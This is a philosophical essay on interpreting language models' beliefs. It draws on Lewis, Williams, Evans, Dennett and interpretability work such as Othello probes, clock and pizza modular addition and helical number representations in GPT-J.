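The rival view gives an attribution a separate bonus for naturalness, measured by how short a definition in terms of physics is. That length depends on the language's logical words as well as its basic predicates. Suppose that *A*, *B* and *C* are perfectly natural properties. Defining the property of having all three takes two connectives ("*A* and *B* and *C*"), while defining the property of having exactly one of *A* and *B* takes four ("(*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)"). If the language has a single connective that means "exactly one of", the second definition takes only one, and the ranking reverses. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, suggests that Lewis would have to say that some connectives are more natural than others.

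It is also unclear why distance from physics should matter to reference. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, imagines two theorists. Sensible Sandy measures the length of definitions in a language whose basic predicates stand for perfectly natural properties, while Crazy Cate uses a language whose basic predicates stand for scrambled versions of them. Sandy can say that her properties are fundamental, but it is odd that charge or charm should help determine what the ancient Romans were talking about, since they had never heard of either. Sandy may answer that her theory assigns the right referents and needs no other defense. Someone who starts from reasonableness can explain more: the Romans learned from experience, and some properties are better to generalize about than others.

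The most serious objection in Williams's 2007 paper would remain even if everyone agreed on the language. It uses a theorem by the logician Leon Henkin, that every consistent theory is true on some interpretation. Henkin's proof shows how to build one. For example, suppose a theory says that something is a dog and something is not. We first introduce a name for an example of each, say "Fido" and "Betsy", and settle any remaining questions about them consistently. We then interpret "Fido" as referring to the number 0, "Betsy" as referring to 1, and "dog" as applying only to 0. Both sentences of the theory are now true statements about numbers.

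Putnam's pairing trick scrambles an interpretation we already have, so the result tends to take longer to describe than the original. Henkin's recipe builds an interpretation from the sentences alone, so the description of the result might be shorter. Williams applies the recipe to everything a community regards as too obvious to question, assuming this does not commit the community to the existence of infinitely many things. The numerical interpretation can then consist of finite lists of the numbers each word applies to.

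Suppose there are 100 simple predicates and 1,000 numbers. The lists then need fewer than 100,000 connectives, if we count the numbers themselves as free. If the sensible interpretation needs 60,000 connectives to define dogs, trees and the rest in terms of quarks, it wins. But in another world that looks the same, quarks might have smaller parts, and only the properties of those parts might be perfectly natural. If this makes the definitions twice as long, the sensible interpretation needs 120,000 connectives and loses. The inhabitants would notice no difference, but their word "dog" would refer to numbers. Williams calls such worlds "Pythagorean". Since nobody knows how long the real definitions are, we cannot rule out that we live in one.

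Someone who measures naturalness by definition length could count some properties from biology or geology as perfectly natural, so that definitions would not have to be given in terms of fundamental physics. Williams objects that this revises our whole picture of what is fundamental for the sake of a theory about language, a very small part of the world.

Weatherson's reply appeals to how people act, not to metaphysics. O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", and Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. If the sentence were about numbers, Daniels would have no reason to go. Michael Morreau suggested that the walk might be an answer in an elaborate sign language. So Weatherson offers an example that involves more effort. When the mayor of New York announced the evacuation of Lower Manhattan before a hurricane, Weatherson packed up and left with an infant. Nobody would go to that trouble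 to make a mathematical remark to a mayor who could not see it.

This reply works because the numerical interpretation fails to make sense of what people do. Williams directed his argument at a theory on which a correct interpretation only has to make our platitudes true as simply as possible. He left open whether Lewis's own theory, which starts from beliefs and desires, has the same problem, and Weatherson gives good reason to think it does not. But the method cannot exclude grue, because crediting people with thoughts about grue makes sense of everything they do. To exclude grue, we still need a claim about what their evidence supports.

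### The interpretation that makes the subject most reasonable

Williams later developed a theory that puts such claims at the center, in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021). He begins with perception. Some thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the room warms. The strip represents the temperature because its function is to respond to it, and he thinks human perceptual states represent things in roughly the same way. On his theory, a person's beliefs and desires are the ones that would make her most rational, given what she perceives and does. He treats facts about which beliefs and actions are justified as a basic part of the theory, along with the physical facts.

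Consistency alone would not be enough to identify the correct interpretation. Williams draws on Lewis's argument to show that we could interpret anyone as having opinions and preferences only about a bubble of space and time around her, and as agnostic and indifferent about everything outside it. Such a person could be perfectly consistent. To exclude this interpretation, Williams requires that the correct one make her as responsive as possible to good reasons. Ordinary experience gives people plenty of reason to have views about things beyond their surroundings.

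Naturalness can still matter on this view. If people have more reason to generalize about a property the more natural it is, then interpreting them as generalizing about natural properties makes them more reasonable. Williams calls this assumption "Inductive Metaphysical Privilege" and admits that it is contentious. It lets him explain why Lewis's preference for natural contents looked right for words like "green", but the preference applies only to concepts that people use for induction. A philosopher who understands "grue" and refuses to generalize with it would be unreasonable if the word meant green, so the correct interpretation is that it means grue. The philosopher's usage does not have to outweigh the greater naturalness of green, as it did on Lewis's account.

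The theory also gives verdicts where naturalness is no help. A community of egoists might blame people for acts they call "wrong", and think that an act is wrong if it fails to serve the agent's own interests. Many philosophers would say that the egoists have a false view about wrongness, not that they are talking about something else. But serving one's own interests may be a property that economists study, as natural as any moral property, and it fits what the egoists say better than a moral property does. A theory that weighs only fit and naturalness therefore implies that they are right about what they call "wrong". Williams also considers how the egoists use the concept to guide blame. Blame is a reasonable response to wrongdoing but not to mere imprudence, so the egoists are thinking about wrongness and are mistaken about it.

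Imogen Dickie has objected that reasonableness can fail to settle what a belief is about when the world is deceptive. Suppose Sally watches red balls turn upward and concludes that all red balls do this, but a demon is hitting them with a tennis racket at whim and their color explains nothing. If redness is as useless for explanation in Sally's world as some gerrymandered alternative, it is hard to see why a belief about redness would be more reasonable. Williams (2021) answers in *Reply to Critics* that a method justifies beliefs if it belongs to a properly functioning system that aims at truth and would be reliable in normal circumstances. Sally's method is sound by this standard, even though her circumstances are abnormal. Reasonableness then depends on what a system is for and which circumstances are normal for it, both of which are easier to state for Sally than for a neural network.

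### What would be reasonable for a language model

None of these philosophers applies the view to language models, so applying it there is an extrapolation. Williams mentions future general AI only to say that he does not want to assume it would think in something like sentences. He also says that predictions about an alien psychology would need an account of alien rationality, which we do not have.

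An interpreter who wants to apply charity first has to decide what evidence the model has. If it had only the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it would be unreasonable for it to believe anything definite about Paris, because the question contains no evidence about the answer. The interpreter would naturally add the text that the model learned from. It is a stretch to call this text evidence that the model still has, because the model can reproduce only some of it. But people also keep reasonable beliefs after forgetting where they got them.

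If an input state represents whatever it has the job of responding to, then a model's input states represent tokens, and its evidence is that certain words occurred. This seems to favor the interpreter who credits the model only with beliefs about what people assert. But it is reasonable for a woman who has learned everything she knows about Paris from books to believe that Paris is the capital of France, and it would be strange for her to have many opinions about the books and none about the city. Limiting a model to beliefs about assertions is rather like a bubble interpretation, with the text inside the bubble and the rest of the world outside. If it is unreasonable for people to limit their beliefs to what is inside their bubbles, it may be unreasonable for a model too.

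The comparison with the reader is imperfect because she has seen cities and knows from dealing with people that they often try to tell the truth. A model trained only on text has only more text to support those assumptions. Charity can't count against the bubble until someone shows that text alone can justify trusting text.

Charity helps even less with desires. Wanting mud is strange for Mary because she is a human being who gets hungry. Nothing comparable makes it strange for a language model to want to say what people say. Developers trained it to predict text, and usually then to give answers that people or other models rated highly. Given that history, wanting to match common opinion looks about as reasonable as wanting to tell the truth. Proper function raises the same doubt, since a system whose function is prediction may not aim at true belief.

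Weatherson suggests that E-naturalness might depend on how human beings in fact generalize. If we hold a model to that standard, we credit it with thoughts about green because green is easy for us to project, even if training has given the model different habits. Williams describes a similar mistake, which is to measure a property's naturalness by how short its English definition is. That measure would at least make shoes and string easy to refer to. But Williams imagines creatures called Ectoplasmians, who live among things for which English has no words. They can surely refer to those things, and a measure based on English would give us no reason to expect that.

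Judging reasonableness by the model's own habits of generalization would help if the two attributions predicted different answers to some question, because we could ask that question and see how the model generalizes. If no possible test separates the attributions, the same answers fit projecting green and projecting grue equally well. We would then have to know which property the model's beliefs are about before we could say which one it projects more easily.

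A standard that did not depend on the learner would avoid the circle. Weatherson mentions the idea that we can project properties that belong to a stable cluster. The anatomy, diet and behavior of a species, for example, go together for underlying biological reasons. Such clusters would be equally good for people and models to learn about. The idea favors green emeralds over grue ones, if something about emeralds keeps their color stable. But it is hard to see how it would help us choose between Paris and assertions about Paris, since cities and what people write about them are both regular enough to learn from.

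For Williams, the correct interpretation is the most reasonable of the candidates, but the organization of a thinker's inner states determines which interpretations are candidates at all. If the states are sentence-like, each candidate assigns contents to their word-like parts, and if they are map-like, it assigns contents to maps. Williams uses this account to explain his view that a creature would not share Sally's beliefs if it had her conscious experiences and behaved just as she does, but its brain looked up each response in an enormous table. If he is right, what researchers find inside a network could eliminate one of two tied attributions before anyone asks which is more reasonable.

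## The view that internal causal structure breaks the tie

In the 1980s, philosophers of language asked whether the causal processes inside a speaker could favor one account of what she knows about the meanings of words over another that fits everything she says equally well. Knowledge of meaning is a narrower topic than belief, but this debate is the clearest precedent for the idea, which Williams's theory leaves open, that the organization of a subject's inner states could rule out one of two tied attributions.

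### A list of sentences or a dictionary

In 1981 Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names, ten predicates and no other words. Speakers form a sentence by joining a predicate to a name, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means *is bald*, then "Fa" means that John is bald. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright 1986) compares two theories of what these speakers understand. One has 100 axioms, each of which gives the meaning of a whole sentence. The other has an axiom for each name, an axiom for each predicate, and one for the rule that a sentence is true if the predicate applies to the thing named. Both theories assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences, so a fluent speaker's use of the language fits both.

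Evans thought that the list and the dictionary differ over causes. On his view, according to the list, the speaker has 100 separate internal states, while according to the dictionary she has twenty, each of which helps explain how she understands ten sentences. If we teach her ten sentences that together use every word once, and she then understands the other ninety without further teaching, she probably has a reusable state for each word. Similarly, if an injury leaves her unable to understand "Fa" or any of the nine other sentences about John, the dictionary explains this better than the list.

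Researchers can disable the parts of a neural network one at a time, without waiting for an injury, and record which abilities disappear together.

Martin Davies, who developed Evans's proposal in 1987, saw that patterns of loss can mislead. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) retells his example. A speaker has memorized the whole list and stored it in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. The cells need two nutrients, one supplied along the rows and the other along the columns. If the supply to John's row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences about him at once, although she learned each of them separately.

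Davies traced the problem to the nutrients being insensitive to the information in the cells, so he asked how the speaker would revise what she knows. If she discovers that "a" names Harry, she needs to make only one change to a dictionary to understand ten sentences differently, whereas with the grid she has to correct ten cells. The blog post doubts that this solves the problem, because someone might invent a counterpart of the nutrients that makes revisions spread too. The same worry applies to networks. If disabling one component ruins many answers, the component may contain something that all those answers depend on, or it may just be a channel that many unrelated computations pass through.

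### What shared causes leave open

Wright accepts that evidence about learning and loss would be highly significant, but he denies that it favors the dictionary. We could keep the list and add the causal hypothesis that a single brain state is involved whenever the speaker understands a sentence containing "a". The list would then predict the same learning and loss, and the hypothesis doesn't mention John. Wright also points out that the dictionary has twenty-one axioms but Evans counts only twenty states. No state corresponds to the rule for combining names with predicates, because Evans already includes the ability to combine them in what he means by understanding each word. Yet the dictionary needs that rule to give any sentence a meaning.

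In *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), Alexander Miller defends Davies's "mirror constraint", the requirement that a theory of meaning reflect the causal structure behind a speaker's understanding. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Miller answers Wright that any theory meant to yield the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms mention. This is a fair reply to the charge that the dictionary is not about meaning, but it doesn't help with ties between belief attributions, because Evans took the meanings of all 100 sentences for granted and asked only how the speaker arrives at them. Two interpreters who disagree about whether a language model believes that Paris is the capital of France or believes that people assert it disagree about the meanings themselves. Both could accept that the model has one reusable state for "Paris" and another for "capital".

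Evans did not think that such tacit knowledge was belief. A rat that once got sick from a food can use what it learned only to avoid that food. Someone who believes that the food is poisonous might also keep it away from her family, feed it to an enemy, or take tiny doses to build up resistance. A speaker's tacit knowledge of an axiom is closer to the rat's state, since she uses it only to speak and to understand. So researchers who find a mechanism that serves only one task in a network have not yet found a belief, even if they are right about what the mechanism represents.

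### Behavioral, physical and computational interpretation

Chalmers classifies attempts to interpret a subject by which facts the interpreter may use. *Behavioral interpretation*, Davidson's project, uses only behavior. *Physical interpretation*, Lewis's project, uses all the physical facts. Chalmers thinks AI researchers have in effect added *computational interpretation*, which starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its environment.

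Two systems can produce the same outputs by different computations, so some attributions that tie for a behavioral interpreter will not tie for a computational one. But if the same model runs on two makes of chip in the same environment, a computational interpreter should attribute the same beliefs to both copies, because the computation is the same.

The environment is on the list because of another of Putnam's thought experiments. On the planet Twin Earth, the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. When people there say "water", they are thinking about that liquid, even if nothing in their heads distinguishes it from our water. Most philosophers accept Putnam's conclusion that some contents depend on a thinker's surroundings. If he was right, a complete record of a network's activations would not always determine what the network believes.

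### Conditions for representing a property

A computational interpreter still needs principles for inferring contents from activations. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three conditions widely accepted by philosophers into tests for representation. To represent a property of the input, a pattern of activations must carry *information* about it, the model must *use* that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to *misrepresent* the property. Harding regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

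Information is the easiest to test. If *Z* is the property and *h* is the activation vector, the information that *h* carries about *Z* is

*I(Z; h)* = *H(Z)* − *H(Z | h)*

where *H(Z)* is our uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H(Z | h)* is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. A successful probe shows that this quantity is fairly high. The condition can eliminate an attribution if the model's activations carry no trace of the property it mentions.

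But activations can carry information that the model never uses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, yet the pond does not represent the word. To test whether the model uses the information, Harding proposes removing it, as in the experiments on grammatical number, and leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. Since nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activations, the removal has to make the property undetectable to every plausible probe, not just the one the researchers trained.

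The third condition, on misrepresentation, excludes contents so permissive that they can never be wrong. Suppose a model judges that "John danced waltzes across the room" is ungrammatical. One explanation is that it represented the noun "waltzes" as a verb. Someone could instead say that the state represents *whatever word activates it*, and so did not misrepresent "waltzes". The condition excludes that content, but not *verb, or noun that looks like a verb*, which could still be wrong about other words.

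None of the three conditions can separate two properties that have the same value on every input in the task. Every example would have the same label for both, so a probe trained for one property would also be a probe for the other. Removing the information about one would remove the information about the other, and both would be misrepresented on the same occasions. Harding lets researchers stipulate the task, so they can add inputs on which the properties differ, if any exist.

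### When an intervention can do more than a question

However, an intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and this can break ties that ordinary questions cannot. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) discusses a network that learned Othello from lists of moves. A probe could read the color of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But a given list of moves always leads to the same board, so the network might have stored only the moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello during its own training and computed the board from the moves. For the same reason, no game could show whether the network tracks the board or just the moves.

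The intervention that swapped a black tile for a white one left the moves in the input unchanged but still changed the network's predictions. The network even predicted legal moves for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. These results are hard to explain if the network works out each prediction directly from the list of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein note that some predictions also seem to rely on a mix of rules of thumb, so the board does not fully explain the network's predictions.

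An interpreter could still hold that the state for a white tile on e4 represents that *the moves so far have left a white tile on e4*. They would have to add that after some interventions the network represents a history that could not have happened. This makes the rival attribution more awkward, but the experiment doesn't contradict it.

Information and causal power are two of five conditions that Goldstein and Levinstein draw from philosophical theories of representation. The others are that representations take part in recognizable reasoning, that their structure matches that of what they represent, and that a selection process produced them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five, with training as the selection process. They leave open whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

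Structure is a useful condition because it can exclude many contents at once. In one experiment, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of zeros with a single 1, and examples of how to describe the 1's position. After examples that used only northerly and easterly directions, the model could also identify southerly and westerly ones. Its state for "south" was evidently related to its state for "north" in roughly the right way. But after a few examples, GPT-3 also succeeded on rotated grids, where the words no longer matched the usual directions. The relations between the directions stayed the same under rotation, so the model must have learned which way was north from the examples.

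### Conditions for belief

Representing a noun's number requires much less than believing something. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) proposes four further standards for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that what researchers read from the state is mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonableness instead, as Lewis would have done, but found that it is harder to test and that true beliefs explain a model's success better than reasonable ones. Accuracy counts against an attribution whose contents are often false where the model performs well. It provides little evidence for or against contents like *true and easy to verify online*, because researchers can only check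 accuracy on questions with settled answers, and true answers to those questions are usually easy to verify online too.

Researchers can test for *coherence* with questions that nobody can answer. We do not know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. It should also have the same belief about "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". This standard could count against a state that represents what people assert, since hardly anyone asserts that the number of stars is even or that it is odd. However, Herrmann and Levinstein include *believed by most Westerners* and *true in world w*, where *w* is a possible world other than ours, among the properties that may be coherent enough to pass. For example, the sentences that are true in a world where Lyon is the capital of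 France are perfectly coherent.

*Uniformity* requires that the same method of reading the state works for different subjects. Suppose an interpreter claims that a model has beliefs about cities but, in medicine, only has beliefs about what people say. That claim would look arbitrary if a single direction in the activations served for both subjects. But a model that tracked what people say on every subject would meet the requirement just as easily as one that tracked truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, because an irregular representation would be of little use to people trying to measure it. That is a good reason for researchers to look for uniform states first, but it gives little support to the view that a uniform content is the correct one, unless what a model believes depends on what is convenient for us.

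The standard of *use* is close to Harding's, but harder to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain. If researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity, and it then recommends the newspaper, that state seems to function as a belief. But accurate beliefs are equally helpful to a model whose goal is to tell the truth and one whose goal is to deceive, and the two would use them differently. The result of an intervention therefore depends on the model's goals as well as its beliefs. An interpreter who adjusts the attributed beliefs and goals together, as Lewis's perverse interpreter does, can often accommodate the result.

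### The clock and the pizza

Addition is a more favorable case, because everyone agrees on the answers and researchers have worked out in detail how some networks reach them. The simplest of these networks do *modular* addition, which works like the hours on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so counting in twelves, 8 + 6 = 2.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a network with a single layer that had learned this kind of addition. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, it began by memorizing the examples in its training data and later changed to a general method. The network placed each number at a point on a circle and added the angles. On a clock face with 0 at the top, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and another 60, and 2 is at 60 degrees. A network can carry out the rotation by multiplying coordinates,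 because

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and there is a similar formula for the sine. Researchers now call this the "clock" algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks and found that many of them used a different algorithm, called "pizza", which averages two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The point halfway between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and twice 7 is 14, which is 2 on the clock. On a single circle, this method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other, like 8 and 2, because the halfway point is the center of the circle and has no direction. A network can compensate by using several circles that space the numbers differently, so that opposite numbers on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues varied the width of the networks and the strength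 of attention, the networks switched abruptly between the two algorithms. Many ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm side by side.

If the numbers run from 0 to 58, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, and a clock network and a pizza network could both answer all of them correctly. A behavioral interpreter who saw only the answers could not tell which network was which, but a computational interpreter could, using evidence from inside the networks. Evans hoped that evidence about causes would play the same role for speakers.

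A later paper makes the difference look smaller. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Networks that add modulo 59 can't use exact remainders like these, because 59 is prime. Instead, one group of neurons in a pizza network responds strongly to numbers about four apart (59 ÷ 15 ≈ 3.93). Other groups have different spacings, and together they single out the answer. The same pattern appears in a clock network. So whether the two kinds of network use the same algorithm depends on whether we describe them in enough detail to distinguish adding angles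 from averaging points.

### One algorithm, several contents

Knowing the algorithm does not settle what its symbols stand for. A network that has learned to add modulo 12 gives 2 when it receives 8 and 6. It may be working out that six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, or that six months after August is February. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. If the network is part of a calendar program, we would naturally say that it represents months, but then we are relying on its environment, as Chalmers allows, rather than its computations.

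Even if we insist that the symbols stand for numbers, we still have to choose which numbers. An interpreter could say that each symbol stands for five times its usual value, counting in twelves. Then "8" stands for 4, "6" stands for 6, and "2" stands for 10. The network still gets this sum right, because 4 + 6 = 10. It also gets every other sum right, because five times *a* plus five times *b* is always five times their sum. This is Putnam's pairing trick again, except that the new pairings preserve addition. Looking at the circles inside the network might not help, because on a circle where the numbers are spaced five times as far apart, "8" sits where we would ordinarily expect 4.

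Mechanism and content therefore vary independently. The clock and pizza mechanisms compute the same sums, and either hours or months can be the content of a single mechanism.

### Trigonometry in language models

A language model's number symbols have more connections than those of a network trained only on sums. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 problems of the form *a* + *b* with numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent.

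All three models represent a number as a *helix*, like the thread of a screw. One part of the representation increases steadily with the number. The rest goes round in circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In 68 + 57, for example, the circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, 5, and the one that repeats every 100 gives the last two digits, 25. Only the steady part distinguishes 25 from 125.

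To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark recorded the activations for *a* in a problem such as *a* + *b* and fitted a helix to them. They then ran the model with a different first number and, partway through, replaced its activations with the helix. If the helix contains the information the model uses, the score for the original answer should rise. In GPT-J it rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they put back the full activations. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a smooth curve without circles by only 3.09. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing all the activations for *a*. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

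Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the main steps of addition in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token of the problem. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. Just 17 of the 448 heads account for 80 percent of the heads' effect. Together, these steps are a version of the clock algorithm. They mention a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied the same three models and argued that the models rely on many rules of thumb in individual neurons, with no definite algorithm.

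The helix has more than one use, unlike the rat's state. It also works well for subtraction and contributes to multiplication, division and simple equations. It did worse than the statistical summary on those last three tasks, so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out. Still, a state that serves several tasks is closer to Evans's idea of belief than one that serves only addition.

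### Adding and quadding again

Kripke's skeptic would say that these models may be quadding. We can answer the original version of the challenge from the models' answers alone, without looking inside them. A model that quadded would give 5 whenever either number was 57 or more, so it would get only 57 × 57 = 3,249 of the 10,000 problems right. Llama got about 9,800. The skeptic can then raise the limit from 57 to 100, just beyond the numbers the researchers used.

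Someone who understands the gears of a mechanical calculator can predict its answers to sums that nobody has entered, and the helix might let us do the same for a language model. But such predictions can fail. Kantamneni and Tegmark also recorded GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360, and found a sharp break at 100 along the direction in which the activations vary most. GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, so it might also add them differently. This isn't evidence that it quadds, and the quickest way to find out is to give it some larger sums. So far, the mechanism only helps us predict answers that we could have checked directly.

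GPT-J gets nearly a fifth of the sums wrong, which raises another problem. An interpreter could say that it is adding and making mistakes, or that it is flawlessly computing a strange function that differs from addition on those sums. If a wrong answer came from the clock algorithm turning slightly too far, it would be natural to call it a mistake in addition. The experiments do not show this, because the researchers replaced activations only on problems that the model gets right. And if Nikankin and colleagues are correct, the model may not have a single procedure that the wrong answers could depart from.

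In the hardest version, the skeptic sets the limit above any number the model could ever receive, which is possible because models can read only so much text at once. Addition and quaddition then agree on every possible input. Someone who accepts Davies's mirror constraint might still prefer addition, because the definition of quaddition has an extra clause about large numbers. If the clock algorithm fully explains how the network computes its answers, nothing in the network corresponds to that clause, since no part of it checks whether a number is over the limit.

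The skeptic can reasonably reply that the clause concerns numbers that never reach the network, so a network that quadds would not need a part to detect them. For numbers below the limit, quadding is just adding. If we insist that content include nothing the mechanism lacks, we also rule out addition, which is defined for infinitely many numbers that the network could never take in. The function that matches the mechanism most closely is addition up to the limit, undefined beyond it.

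We can say that the model adds only if we can say how it would go on without the limit. A larger network could contain the current one and keep using the clock algorithm, but another could contain it and give 5 for every larger number. Lewis would choose the first because adding is going on in the same way and quadding is not. The mirror constraint gives no basis for choosing, because the model lacks the parts that would distinguish the two networks.

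## The view that behavior is enough

People explained each other's actions in terms of beliefs and desires for thousands of years before anyone knew how brains work. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, but he could still tell what his students believed. Some philosophers conclude that a belief is a pattern in what a subject does and would do, and that it doesn't require any particular internal machinery. If they are right, the best interpretation of everything a language model would say is correct, and nothing researchers find in its activations could show otherwise.

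In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, in that there is an objective fact inside the person, which observers make educated guesses about. On the second, it is like having style or talent, which nobody would look for by examining the person's body. Dennett takes a position between the two, that beliefs are real but we can see them only by treating a subject as a rational agent and predicting what it will do.

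### Indeterminacy and prediction

The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language with only the speakers' behavior as evidence. The speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate this as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit", since one is never present without the other, and could adjust the translations of words like "same" to keep everything else consistent. Quine concluded that several systems of translation would be equally legitimate. Darmstadter (1973), in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, points out that this is awkward for our ordinary notion of belief. Two legitimate systems may give the same sentence translations that differ in truth value, so whether a speaker who sincerely assents to it believes something true seems to depend on which system we use.

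Davidson also accepted some indeterminacy, but he compared it to the choice between temperature scales, where 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. The comparison fits when two interpretations are different notations for the same facts. It is harder to apply to the two interpreters who disagree about Paris, because one of the beliefs they attribute could be true while the other was false.

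Dennett's starting point is that interpretation is useful mainly for prediction. If we know that a chess player wants to win and understands the game, we can usually rule out about ninety percent of the legal moves. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he uses a grid of 900 black and white dots to explain what makes a pattern real. Listing the color of every dot takes 900 bits. If the rows consist of ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, with a few mistakes, we can describe the grid much more briefly by giving the rule and the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern exists if some description is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. A belief attribution similarly summarizes a great deal of behavior, and a few exceptions don't make it false.

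More than one description can pass this test, since Dennett says that *any* description that improves on the full list describes a real pattern. If two belief attributions summarize a subject's behavior equally well, they both pass. Dennett accepted this consequence, and thought that no deeper fact decides between interpretations with equally good support. So he agreed with Quine and Davidson that some ties are permanent, but he gives a practical reason not to worry about them, since we can use either interpretation to predict what the subject will do.

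### Interpretationism for language models

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies this approach to language models. On the version of interpretationism it discusses, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if that hypothesis explains its behavior well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances, and is easy to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts almost nothing, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants to. By contrast, if we know that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy some, and that she won't want more after several cups. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when she will want coffee.

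If someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may add that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. It is far easier to explain this by saying that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history, and has some general beliefs about such professors, than by listing the model's weights and training data. Lederman and Mahowald do not expect better interpretability to undermine this explanation, just as neuroscience has not shown that people lack beliefs.

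However, Lederman and Mahowald's own discussion of ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, shows that an explanation in terms of internals can sometimes be better than one in terms of beliefs. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist well enough to fool some people. They say it has no beliefs because describing it as a lookup table predicts its behavior, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs to it does. So internals are irrelevant only as long as the account of them is too complicated to use. An account of a whole language model is probably too complicated, but an account of how it does a particular task may not be. The clock algorithm for addition, for example, is fairly easy to understand.

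Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute over whether such patterns are enough for real belief. He says a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behavior as that of a believer, using an appropriate scheme of interpretation. A model can have quasi-beliefs whether or not it has beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA would then have a quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to, although the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model does not feel like one of degree. He thinks we will eventually have to find out which quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. Quasi-belief does not break the tie either. If the model's behavior fits both a belief about Paris and a belief about what people say, the choice depends on what makes a scheme of interpretation appropriate, and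 Lewis and his critics disagree about that.

### Why internal evidence needs behavior

Researchers who look for beliefs inside a network often list the features that beliefs should have, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards, and then look for an internal state that has them. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that this method is too fragile because states other than beliefs can have the same features.

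Their main example is *acceptance*. A family planning house repairs might accept the highest cost estimate for its budget without believing it. What people accept guides their actions, has to be fairly coherent, and can concern any subject, so it resembles belief in most of the ways researchers test. Philosophers distinguish the two by how they respond to a change in circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe trained on labeled true and false sentences could detect this difference.

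They also warn that a probe's results depend on how researchers label the data. In the Othello network, labeling the squares "black" and "white" gave very different results from labeling them "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a probe for truth might do just as well if its labels meant "widely believed by experts".

Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience to show how behavior can guide the search for mechanisms. Some fish find their way in the dark with weak electric fields, and when two of them meet, they adjust their fields to avoid interfering with each other. Researchers first studied this by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They later watched the fish hunt and realized that such broad signals usually come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For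 language models, Friedman and Duede propose watching behavior in many kinds of conversation, with different instructions, prompts, tools and earlier text.

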